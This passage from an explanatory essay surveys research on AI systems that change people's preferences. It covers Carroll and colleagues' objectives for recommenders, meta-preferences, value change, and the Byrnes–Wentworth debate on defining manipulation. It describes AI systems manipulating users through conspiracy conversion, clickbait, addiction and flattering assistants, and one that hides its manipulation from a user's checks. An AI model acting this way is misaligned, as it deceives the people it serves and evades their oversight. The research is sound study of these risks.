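Another way to remove an incentive is to make a system short-sighted, but researchers have disagreed about whether this works. Krueger and colleagues favoured keeping systems short-sighted. Others gave examples in which a system with a horizon of one step would still have an incentive to exert influence, and YouTube tried a longer horizon partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by showing that changing the horizon has three different effects.

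A shorter horizon makes some kinds of influence impossible to learn. If it takes ten conversations to talk someone into a new political view, a system whose training horizon covers only five can never be rewarded for the result. The same limit would prevent it from learning to teach a difficult concept over ten lessons.

With a shorter horizon, a system can also do better by not influencing a person. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, a system can either leave a person alone and gain 1 point per step, or influence them. If it influences them, it loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on, as the benefits wear off and eventually become losses. The system can't switch once it has started.

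| Steps in the horizon | Total from influencing | Total from leaving alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 | Leave alone |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Leave alone |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Influence |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Influence |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Leave alone |

A designer who found this system manipulating people at a horizon of 10 could stop it by shortening the horizon to 5 or lengthening it to 16. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is best at every odd horizon and no even one, though they don't expect such cases in practice.

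When the benefits of influence don't wear off, a long horizon is more clearly dangerous. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about a simple deterministic setting in which a certain action by the system permanently replaces a person's initial standard of evaluation with another. Each step's reward depends on the person's standard at that moment. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step from the changed person than any policy could earn by leaving the person unchanged, then every optimal policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough.

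The system gives up some reward once to change someone but keeps the gain, as with the irritating right-wing article that raised later clicks on left-wing ones. The theorem doesn't show that a real learning algorithm would find this strategy, and real people can often change back. The theorem also applies equally to a user who becomes a bigot and one who learns to enjoy opera, because it depends only on which version of the user produces more reward.

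The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a system with a short horizon can overlook the long-term losses that influence causes. Suppose an honest headline gets 0.4 clicks on average and a misleading one gets 0.6, but after one misleading headline the user loses trust and gives every later headline only 0.2. A system that looks only one step ahead ignores the later losses and chooses the misleading headline. Over ten steps it earns 2.4 clicks, compared with 4 for honest headlines throughout.

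Carroll and colleagues use a clickbait example of this kind to show that even a one-step system can have an incentive for influence. It counts as an incentive only in their broader sense of the term, because the system gains nothing from the user's loss of trust. They treat showing ordinary news as the baseline for doing nothing, because a site that ranks posts by votes would probably show it by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

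A longer horizon mostly fixes the clickbait problem. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system that plans over a fixed number of steps shows proper news until the last step, then switches to clickbait because the user's distrust can no longer affect later steps. If the system instead plans afresh at every step, always looking at least two steps ahead, it never shows clickbait to a user who still trusts it. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube successfully tested a longer horizon as a way to discourage clickbait.

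But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough for a system to learn to make people addicted, which a one-step system could not plan to do. Carroll and colleagues present this as a hypothetical and say it is still unclear whether real recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies. If recommenders do, no single horizon would avoid both problems, and a company would have to decide which kind of influence it considered worse.

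### When changing the person is the job

Removing incentives can also remove a system's reason to do its job. A tutoring program is supposed to change what its pupils know. Suppose a pupil can answer 4 out of 10 questions about fractions, and a good lesson would raise this to 8. If the designers treat the pupil's understanding as delicate, and score the tutor as if that understanding had stayed at its default, the lesson still scores 4 and the tutor has no reason to give it. The tutor would still have an incentive to give away answers, because giving away two would raise the score to 6 without changing what the pupil understands.

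The designers of a fractions tutor can class a pupil's knowledge of fractions as something the tutor may change, while protecting things like the pupil's political opinions or confidence. This is harder in therapy, where people often want to change how they see themselves and what they care about. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user called Charlie who starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained to satisfy Charlie's initial preferences would probably encourage these patterns, even if Charlie would later have come to question them. Protecting the user's original views would therefore make the chatbot worse at therapy.

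In the comments on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, one reader argues that influence with consent is guidance, therapy or coaching rather than manipulation, and that people can sometimes work out in advance which kinds of influence they would later approve of. Another replies that a fair number of people agree to coaching or therapy and later feel that the coach or therapist manipulated them. On this view, consent doesn't cover everything the helper might do. People who consent are predicting, from what they know of the helper's character and ability, that they will later be glad of the change.

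Approval given afterwards is even less reliable because, as Byrnes notes, successful brainwashing would leave its victim happy about it. A person could instead ask the AI to report anything they might consider manipulative, and then veto it. This would stop a good deal of ordinary manipulation, but another commenter objects that a system with something to gain could keep the person from asking, or behave so that an honest answer sounded harmless.

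The formal models don't yet represent consent well. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in their model, a person who doesn't want to be influenced can express this only indirectly, through their ratings of the system's actions. They suggest letting people also rate how the system changes them. Charlie could then approve of becoming less anxious but object to becoming dependent on the chatbot, even if both changes would make the conversations more pleasant.

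### Advisers who don't mind what people conclude

Indifference looks more attractive for an adviser. An indifferent adviser would supply relevant information and have no preference about what the listener ends up wanting. Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions about manipulation well. But Byrnes cares most about future AI systems that learn and plan somewhat as human brains do, and rejects indifference for them. Byrnes thinks their most important use would be to discover important truths, especially about how to make advanced AI safe, and explain them to people.

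Byrnes argues that such an AI cannot explain something new and unintuitive unless it cares whether the listener understands it. If it didn't care, it would be incomprehensible or produce "slop". A good explainer notices where someone is confused and looks for a clearer way to put the point, so they choose words for their effect on the listener's beliefs. Since beliefs and desires are entangled, they also choose words partly for their effect on what the listener will want.

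The argument is strongest for new ideas that nobody has explained successfully, because the system has no good explanation to copy and must find out what works on the listener. For familiar subjects, a system could imitate explanations that have worked for other people, and Byrnes makes no claim about language models, which learn largely by imitation. The model in *Just the Facts* changed minds even without instructions to persuade, but the facts in such conversations are mostly well known.

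One commenter replies that an AI could aim to improve people's understanding and ignore what follows from it. If it were helping a company write rules for the company's future models, for example, it could explain the relevant considerations to the staff without taking into account how its explanation would affect the rules. If it thought the staff were about to make a mistake, it should leave a note giving its reasons rather than slant the discussion to get a different result. The commenter accepts that this might make some of the AI's help worse, but thinks answering people's questions this way would still do a great deal of good.

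The proposal seems workable for cases like the car tax. A company could test whether users understood how the tax would affect traffic, bus fares and pollution, and score its assistant on their answers, regardless of what they thought of the tax. People can agree about these effects and still disagree about whether the tax is worth it. This would remove much of the reason to flatter users or tell them what they already believed, compared with training the assistant on their approval.

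But an assistant that ignores the conclusion can still push people towards it. Suppose the benefits of the tax are easy to explain, while the main objection depends on a subtle point about how commuters would respond. An assistant with limited time would get the best test results by concentrating on the benefits, and its users would tend to end up in favour of the tax. The same problem arose with the angry speeches, though the cause there was interest rather than ease of explanation. Giving the objection more weight in the test would help, but somebody would have to decide how much it deserved.

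What people want also affects what they are willing to understand. A smoker who is afraid to learn the risk may avoid thinking about it at all. Before explaining it, an adviser might have to make the smoker less defensive or more hopeful about quitting, which changes how the smoker feels about smoking. An adviser barred from doing this would often fail to explain the risk.

In other cases, the understanding and the change in desire may not be two separate things. For example, someone in therapy might realize that they chose their career only to please a parent. To credit a chatbot with this insight but not with its effect on what the client wants, the scoring would have to use a hypothetical client who fully understood the point but still cared about the parent's approval exactly as much as before. Such a client may be as rare as the player who learned to use the mace without coming to overrate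 it, and some therapists would say that the client had not really understood.

Carroll and colleagues point out that current methods of learning what people want mix preferences with beliefs, moods and passing states, so someone who turns down breakfast because they have just eaten may appear to have changed their tastes. Designers could model beliefs separately, but they would then need to ensure that the system could not raise its score by making people's beliefs less accurate. One way is to judge the system's actions as the person would if their beliefs were correct, but that requires deciding which beliefs are correct.

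Byrnes's own case is among the hardest. If an AI convinces a company's engineers that the system they are building is likely to escape their control, most of them will want to stop building it. Even if the AI's training neither rewarded nor penalized that decision, the engineers would still change their minds. Whether the AI had advised or manipulated them would depend largely on whether its explanation was accurate and left out nothing important. A diagram of the AI's incentives cannot show that.

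## Whose preferences should judge the change

Carroll and colleagues begin their 2024 paper on changing preferences with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. The paper asks which of the two requests the assistant should obey. The question is harder if the assistant caused the change. Suppose its training rewarded it for Alice's satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than urging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

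Most of the methods described so far implicitly favor one side of this disagreement. Training for engagement favors the preferences Alice has at each moment she uses the product, while a frozen model of her original opinions favors the ones she started with. Carroll and colleagues built a model in which designers have to state which preferences they favor, and used it to look for a general rule that chooses well.

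### A model in which the judge can change

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a rule for the reward at each step. The reward rule stays the same throughout.

A dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, adds the person's standard of evaluation, θ, which includes anything that affects how they rate what the system does, such as their beliefs and moods. An action can change both the state and the standard, so the model gives the probability of each new pair (*s*′, θ′), given the current pair (*s*, θ) and the action *a*. Each standard has its own reward function, *R*(θ, *s*, *a*, *s*′), which assigns a value to any step, even one that the person lives through with a different standard. For example, someone sober can object to what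 they will want when drunk.

A policy is optimal by a standard θ if no other policy has a higher expected total score when every step is scored by θ. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal by every standard the person could come to hold.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing keeps or restores his original views. With his original views, Bob rates each step of being shown the theories at −100 and each step of being left alone at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates being shown them at +100 and being left alone at −100. The table gives the totals over ten steps.

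| Policy | Rated by the original Bob | Rated by the converted Bob | Rated by Bob as he is at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave him alone | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Always show conspiracies | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

The two Bobs disagree about which policy is best, so the example is normatively ambiguous. The last column adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, which is roughly what a recommender maximises when it learns to get the most clicks over many steps. Over two steps, showing conspiracies totals 0 and leaving Bob alone totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and the system does better by converting him over any horizon of three or more steps.

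An ordinary MDP could include Bob's standard in the state, like any other fact about the world, but someone would still have to decide which standard to use to rate each step. The obvious choice is the standard Bob holds at the time, but a system optimized for those ratings converts him.

Relying on a person's original standard, such as Bob's, can go wrong, as Carroll and colleagues show in their second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet he dislikes it, and rates each step at −10. A system that serves his initial wishes will make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he is, because it still judges every step by those wishes. Derek's change of heart doesn't raise the system's score,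 so a test for instrumental control incentives would not flag the system.

### Eight ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could train a system to maximise. The table shows what a system maximising each one would do to Derek, and to Bob when he starts with his original views and more than two steps remain.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Bob | Derek |
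|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as they are at each step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final | The person as they are at the end | Convert him | Make him a poet until the last step |
| Initial | The person as they were at the start | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been if the system had done nothing | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
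| Constrained real-time | The current person, but the system may not alter how their standard develops | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | The current person, for the next step only | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every possible version of the person, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

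The real-time objective is appealing because the current person is living through the moment. But adding up the ratings of different selves assumes that their numbers are on the same scale. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, they rate everything 20 points higher, giving 25 and 20. Both selves prefer to be left alone. Yet over ten steps, leaving the person alone gives a total rating of 50, while influencing them at every step except the last gives 185.

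A defender of this objective could say that if Bob really minded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should have given it a much lower rating. With 100 steps to go, he would have to rate the first showing below −8,900 to protect himself. But then the converted Bob could raise his own ratings in reply, and the original Bob could lower his again. Carroll and colleagues point out that this escalation never settles, and compare it to strategic voting.

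The final objective adds up the ratings that the person would give every step in hindsight. This is attractive because people often judge better after the event, but it gives a system even more freedom to change them. Bob's conversion is now worthwhile over a single step, since the converted Bob rates it at +100. The system keeps Derek working as a poet until the last step and then lets him stop, which restores his old ambition. He therefore approves, in hindsight, of all the poetry he wrote. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles this objective, because people rate an answer after reading it.

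The initial objective was supposed to remove the system's incentive to change anyone's preferences. Besides making Derek miserable, it can cause what Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy content. If he later recovers by chance, it will convert him again. Asking him for his preferences every few months might not help, because if he is still locked in, he would ask for more conspiracy content.

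The myopic objective still allows clickbait, and a system trained on it may be less short-sighted than it looks. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, picking the one it predicted would lead to the most viewing in the whole session. That prediction depends on what the recommender will show next. Carroll and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, if a company repeatedly deploys such a system and retrains it on the new data, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans ahead.

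A designer who uses the privileged objective picks one standard and applies it throughout, which is fine if the designer picks well. One candidate is an ideal observer's standard, but the philosopher Roderick Firth thought such an observer would have to be omniscient, and no designer can consult one. Even a good standard can lead the system to change the person into someone who no longer holds it, as Derek's standard does.

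### Following the natural course

The natural-shifts objective comes from Carroll and colleagues' 2022 work on safe shifts. At each step, it averages the ratings under every set of preferences the person might have had by then if the system had done nothing, weighted by how likely each set was. This avoids lock-in because the preferences used for evaluation change as the person's would have.

An average of this kind can produce odd results. Suppose that Bob might have become a conspiracy theorist anyway, because of his friends. If there is a 10 per cent chance that this would have happened by a given step, leaving him alone scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 and showing him conspiracies scores −80, so the system leaves him alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, leaving him alone scores −45 and showing him conspiracies scores 0, so the system shows him conspiracies, even if he has resisted his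 friends so far.

The objective also rates the system's actions by the standard of someone they haven't affected, who may not know what they are like to experience. Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone, so his natural self wants him to be a poet. The earlier clickbait example has the same problem. A reader who had seen only honest headlines would still trust the site, and by that reader's standard, ten misleading headlines are worth 6 clicks and ten honest ones 4. The system therefore shows only misleading headlines, although the real reader loses trust after the first one.

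Carroll and colleagues also criticize the objective because it does not aim to help people become better than they would have been anyway. If someone would otherwise have stayed anxious for life, it uses their anxious self's preferences to judge any change.

### Forbidding influence altogether

The constrained objective scores policies by the person's current ratings, but allows only those under which the person's standard develops with exactly the same probabilities as if the system did nothing. It therefore rules out converting Bob and making Derek a poet, whatever the benefits. Kanwal and Tran's influence budget is a looser version of this constraint.

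The limit is so strict that in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy the objective selects is to do nothing. If θ includes beliefs, even telling Alice that a restaurant has closed breaks the limit. Carroll and colleagues would generally prefer not to count a change of belief as a change of standard, but in their model the designer decides.

The constraint is also looser in one respect than it looks, because it fixes only probabilities. Suppose 30 per cent of a site's users would have become conspiracy theorists without the recommender. A recommender that could convert people and protect them might convert the 30 per cent who would then click the most, and protect everyone else. The proportions would be the same as without the recommender, but it would have decided who changed.

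### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal allows a policy to influence a person if every standard the person could come to hold gives the policy at least as high an expected total as doing nothing. They call such a policy "unambiguously desirable". From the policies that pass, the designer then picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one standard without being worse by another.

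One case where this rule works is that of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But both of these future selves and the undecided Taylor agree that staying undecided is worst, so the rule allows an AI to encourage Taylor towards either career. The rule avoids the weakness of the real-time objective because it doesn't require comparing how strongly different selves feel, though it doesn't determine which career to encourage. Carroll and colleagues suggest that voting rules might one day help to share the benefits among the selves, but for now the choice is arbitrary, even though it would determine Taylor's career.

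Doing nothing always passes the first test, because the test requires only that each self's total for a policy be no worse than its total for doing nothing. The designer therefore always has an acceptable policy, but when the selves disagree, doing nothing may be the only one. Any policy that ever shows Bob a conspiracy theory is worse than inaction for the original Bob, so the system leaves him alone, and Derek's assistant also does nothing.

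The rule also gives a veto to versions of a person who don't exist yet and perhaps never should. Suppose the system could show Bob a guide to spotting false stories, which the original Bob would welcome and the converted Bob would hate. The converted Bob will exist only if the system converts him, but the mere possibility is enough for his objection to block the guide. If the system couldn't show conspiracy theories, the rule would allow the guide, provided nothing else could convert Bob.

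Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks causing bad influence or is too cautious to be much use. Their examples, which are tiny and use numbers they chose themselves, show that each objective can fail but not how often a real system would. They suggest that a designer who can find no action that every self would accept should ask whether to build the system at all. They are still fairly hopeful, because people often manage to help one another in acceptable ways without any theory of changing selves.

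### The same numbers, a different story

The failure of these eight objectives does not rule out that another could succeed. Carroll and colleagues make a more general argument through a story about a woman called Diana and her AI personal trainer.

Diana is tired. The trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energetic, or leave her alone, which leaves her tired. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energetic, she rates a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she will be too tired to want it.

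Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, because the two stories have the same states, actions, effects and ratings. Yet many people would say the trainer should nudge Diana and the recommender should not convert Bob. An objective that uses only these numbers must treat the two cases alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong. Of the eight objectives, the five that don't convert Bob also don't get Diana to exercise, and the two that get her to exercise also convert Bob. The eighth, the privileged objective, can do either, but only because the designer has already decided which self to trust.

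Not everyone will agree with both verdicts. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nudging Diana could be paternalistic, since she may have good reason to want some peace. But the argument requires only one pair of cases with the same structure and different right answers, and people who disagree about Diana can probably think of another pair.

A more serious objection is that the model leaves out relevant facts. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, and exercise is good for most people. If the model recorded whether each self's beliefs were true, or whether Diana had hired the trainer to do exactly this, the two cases would no longer look the same. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but reply that designers will rarely manage to include everything relevant, especially for a system such as a social media feed, which can influence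 people's politics, hobbies and travel plans at once.

Given this objection, the argument shows only that a person's ratings, and the way they change, are not enough to determine which influence is undue. A richer formal model might still succeed, but whoever built it would have to decide that truth matters, and which beliefs are true. Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective of the kind they study turns a DR-MDP back into an ordinary MDP with a single fixed reward, so there is no technical obstacle to training a system on whichever answer the designer prefers.

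### Asking people how they want to change

The numbers don't include what people think of their own preferences. Diana may not want a nudge but may wish she were the kind of person who did, while Bob has no such wish. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that only this kind of information can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

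A meta-preference is a preference about a preference. For example, someone might enjoy a film but wish they didn't, which is a guilty pleasure, or dislike exercise and wish they enjoyed it. People also have preferences about what they will like in future. Someone who dislikes mushrooms might want to come to like them, so as not to miss out on the cooking. People also care how their preferences change, which the researchers call a preference-change preference. Most people are happy to change through their own study or experience, but object when someone else changes their preferences without permission.

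Ashton and Franklin criticise the earlier methods on these grounds. They think penalising the wrong kind of shift is a promising idea, but that random recommendations are a poor way to define the right kind. They also think removing a system's incentive to change people is the wrong aim, because some users like how a recommender changes them. A system that kept the mushroom-hater's tastes unchanged would fail that person.

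They propose that a recommender able to predict how an item would change someone should tell that person, and show the item only if they agree. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content, though not about its effect on them. A recommender could also show users the tastes it has inferred. If it had inferred a taste for 1970s musicals, the user could say whether that was right, and the recommender could treat a few odd clicks as an accident.

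Companies have had little commercial reason to work this way. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), recommender systems have largely abandoned users' stated preferences, such as ratings, because past behaviour is a better predictor of future behaviour. But when someone indulges a guilty pleasure, their behaviour conflicts with their meta-preferences, so a good predictor of clicks may be a bad guide to what the person wants to become.

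Meta-preferences can change too, though Ashton and Franklin expect them to be more stable than ordinary preferences. Walking past a burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, whereas a long illness might change both. But they admit that a recommender could set out to change the meta-preference first and then change the preference with the user's full agreement, though they don't know how easy this would be. Asking about preferences over meta-preferences wouldn't help, since a system might influence those as well.

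Asking the question can also influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research suggesting that people partly construct their preferences when someone asks about them. In one classic experiment, people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when they heard how many patients survive it than when they heard how many die, although the odds were the same. A recommender could ask whether a user would like to "care more about your community" or to "become more loyal to your side", and get different answers about the same videos. If its reward depended on consent, it would have an incentive to find the wording that made users most likely to agree.

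### Approval before and after

A designer could require that people approve of a change both before and after it happens. Brainwashing would usually fail this test because people wouldn't approve of it beforehand, and therapy that the client came to resent would fail for lack of approval afterward. Bob's conversion also fails, because the original Bob rejects it.

The test would also block some good changes. The woman who had never wanted to go to university, because nobody in her town expected girls to go, might well have refused an offer to make her want it. The test would then rule out the change, even if she would have been very glad of it afterwards.

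Gradual change causes the opposite problem. Suppose a system takes Bob through twenty small steps, from mild distrust of one newspaper to belief in a worldwide plot. Every step passes, because he is already suspicious enough to agree to it beforehand and is glad of it afterward. Yet at the start Bob would have rejected becoming the person he is at the end, so the designer would have to ask him about the whole change in advance. But that would also let him veto changes he could understand only by going through them.

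Nora Ammann proposes judging the process of change instead of asking the person's earlier or later self about the result. In *The Value Change Problem* (2023), a sequence of posts, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement rules out some of the cautious objectives, because a system that locks in Bob's first preferences, or forbids every departure from the natural course, may prevent legitimate changes in his values.

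Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. One is bored by it but suspects there is something to it, and spends weeks listening and going to concerts. The other joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make members love it. Both end up with the same new taste, so the difference must be in how they acquired it. Ammann suggests that a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and can still slow, stop or redirect it. A third person, who becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommender kept offering videos about it, falls somewhere in between. Ammann presents this as a starting point, to be tested on harder cases such as raising children.

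This standard explains why most people object to the cult, and it doesn't require us to decide whether jazz is good. But being able to stop does little to protect someone who no longer wants to. The converted Bob could close the video app at any moment, and he keeps watching because he now enjoys it. To call his conversion illegitimate, we would have to say that his wish to continue doesn't count because of how he came to have it. We would then have to ask whether Bob directed the formation of that wish, which depends on what he wanted earlier. If we trace this back far enough, we reach influences that nobody chooses, such as parents and schools.

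### Whether the concept rests on a mistake

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes suspects that this regress has no end because the everyday idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of the mind. People tend to imagine that their real choices begin with a self that nothing else causes, so they feel manipulated when their action seems to begin with someone else's will. For example, if someone lies about what a button does and you press it, the press seems to come from the liar's will rather than yours.

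Byrnes argues that our wants have no uncaused beginning. For example, an empty stomach releases a hormone that makes people want food, and someone who thinks about this may feel slightly less in control of what they eat. The better we can explain a decision, the less it seems to belong to the person who made it. A very capable AI could explain nearly all of our decisions, so it might model people as systems that respond predictably to whatever it does, and have no useful way to distinguish advising them from manipulating them.

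Whether people call an influence "counsel" or "manipulation" also depends on whether they like the result. People who become good at changing others' minds generally keep doing it and think of it as leadership or inspiration. Byrnes worries that an AI that sincerely wants not to manipulate anyone could do the same. If it also wanted people to feel as much pleasure as possible, it might slowly shift society's norms toward that goal while regarding each step as helpful advice.

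Byrnes tentatively concludes that manipulation has no "True Name", the AI researcher John Wentworth's term for a definition precise enough to rely on when a powerful system is pursuing a goal. Related ideas such as empowerment and responsibility probably have none either, or at least none that would help with alignment.

This doesn't mean people should stop using the word "manipulation". Byrnes gives the example of the moon, which seems to follow us as we walk at night. The illusion is harmless, and someone who has it can still calculate a spacecraft's route to the moon by ignoring the illusion and using physics. An AI that predicted people well might likewise ignore intuitions about free will, along with the idea of manipulation, which depends on them and was supposed to restrain the AI.

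One commenter objects that manipulation can be described without free will. In the commenter's example, one agent tells another falsehoods, and the second believes them and then acts in ways that serve the first agent's preferences at the expense of its own. Ward and colleagues' definition of deception shows that something like this can be made exact. Byrnes replies that the section on free will was meant to prepare readers for the possibility that no precise definition exists, and that the post also considers definitions that don't depend on free will. The commenter's example is easy because the victim's preferences stay the same and can serve as the standard. It doesn't show how to judge a system that changes the preferences themselves, perhaps by telling the truth.

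Another commenter accepts that there is no sharp line but thinks people can draw a good enough one case by case, and that an AI could learn from their judgments. Byrnes sees this as giving up on a definition. He fears it brings back the original problem, because a system that can shift people's judgment can also shift where they draw the line.

### What a mind needs among its own parts

Wentworth replies to Byrnes that a precise notion of non-manipulation probably does exist, because any general intelligence would need one internally. Such a mind solves a large problem by dividing it into smaller ones and giving each to a part of itself. One part could often do its job better by taking over another part and changing that part's goal. If this happened all the time, the mind could never finish anything complicated. General intelligence is possible, so there must be some way for the parts to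 work together without manipulating one another, and perhaps different minds would arrive at much the same way. Wentworth admits that this argument doesn't indicate what the solution is.

Byrnes answers with the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wet sweater. The only way to dry it in time is to use the dryer on its highest heat, which would shrink it. Byrnes explains that the part of the mind in charge of drying doesn't delete the goal of looking nice because the mind has no such separate part. Thinking is more like looking at a large painting, where the eye focuses on one area while the rest remains in view as context. The person thinks about drying the sweater with the evening, which they actually care about, still at the back of their mind. The only lesson for AI is then the familiar one that it should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and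 drop any plan that would offend them.

Wentworth thinks the example slightly misses the point. The drying part would gain nothing by deleting the other goal, but it would gain by taking more of the person's attention, as happens when people get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes agrees, but says that people later notice they have failed at what they really wanted, and learn from it. A third commenter thinks Wentworth's argument survives even if the mind has no separate parts. A full technical account of what keeps a person's thoughts working towards the same end might also explain how an AI could work with a person without manipulating them.

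That may be true, but within one mind, a larger goal can settle which changes to a smaller goal are interference and which are sensible corrections. The person wants to dry the sweater only to look nice, so changes to the goal of drying it can be judged by that larger goal. Even Byrnes's account of learning from mistakes relies on there being something the person really wanted all along. The original Bob and the converted Bob have no larger goal that both accept, and neither do the two Alices. A rule that kept the parts of one mind from corrupting each other could therefore be precise and still not determine whether Alice's assistant should order the food.
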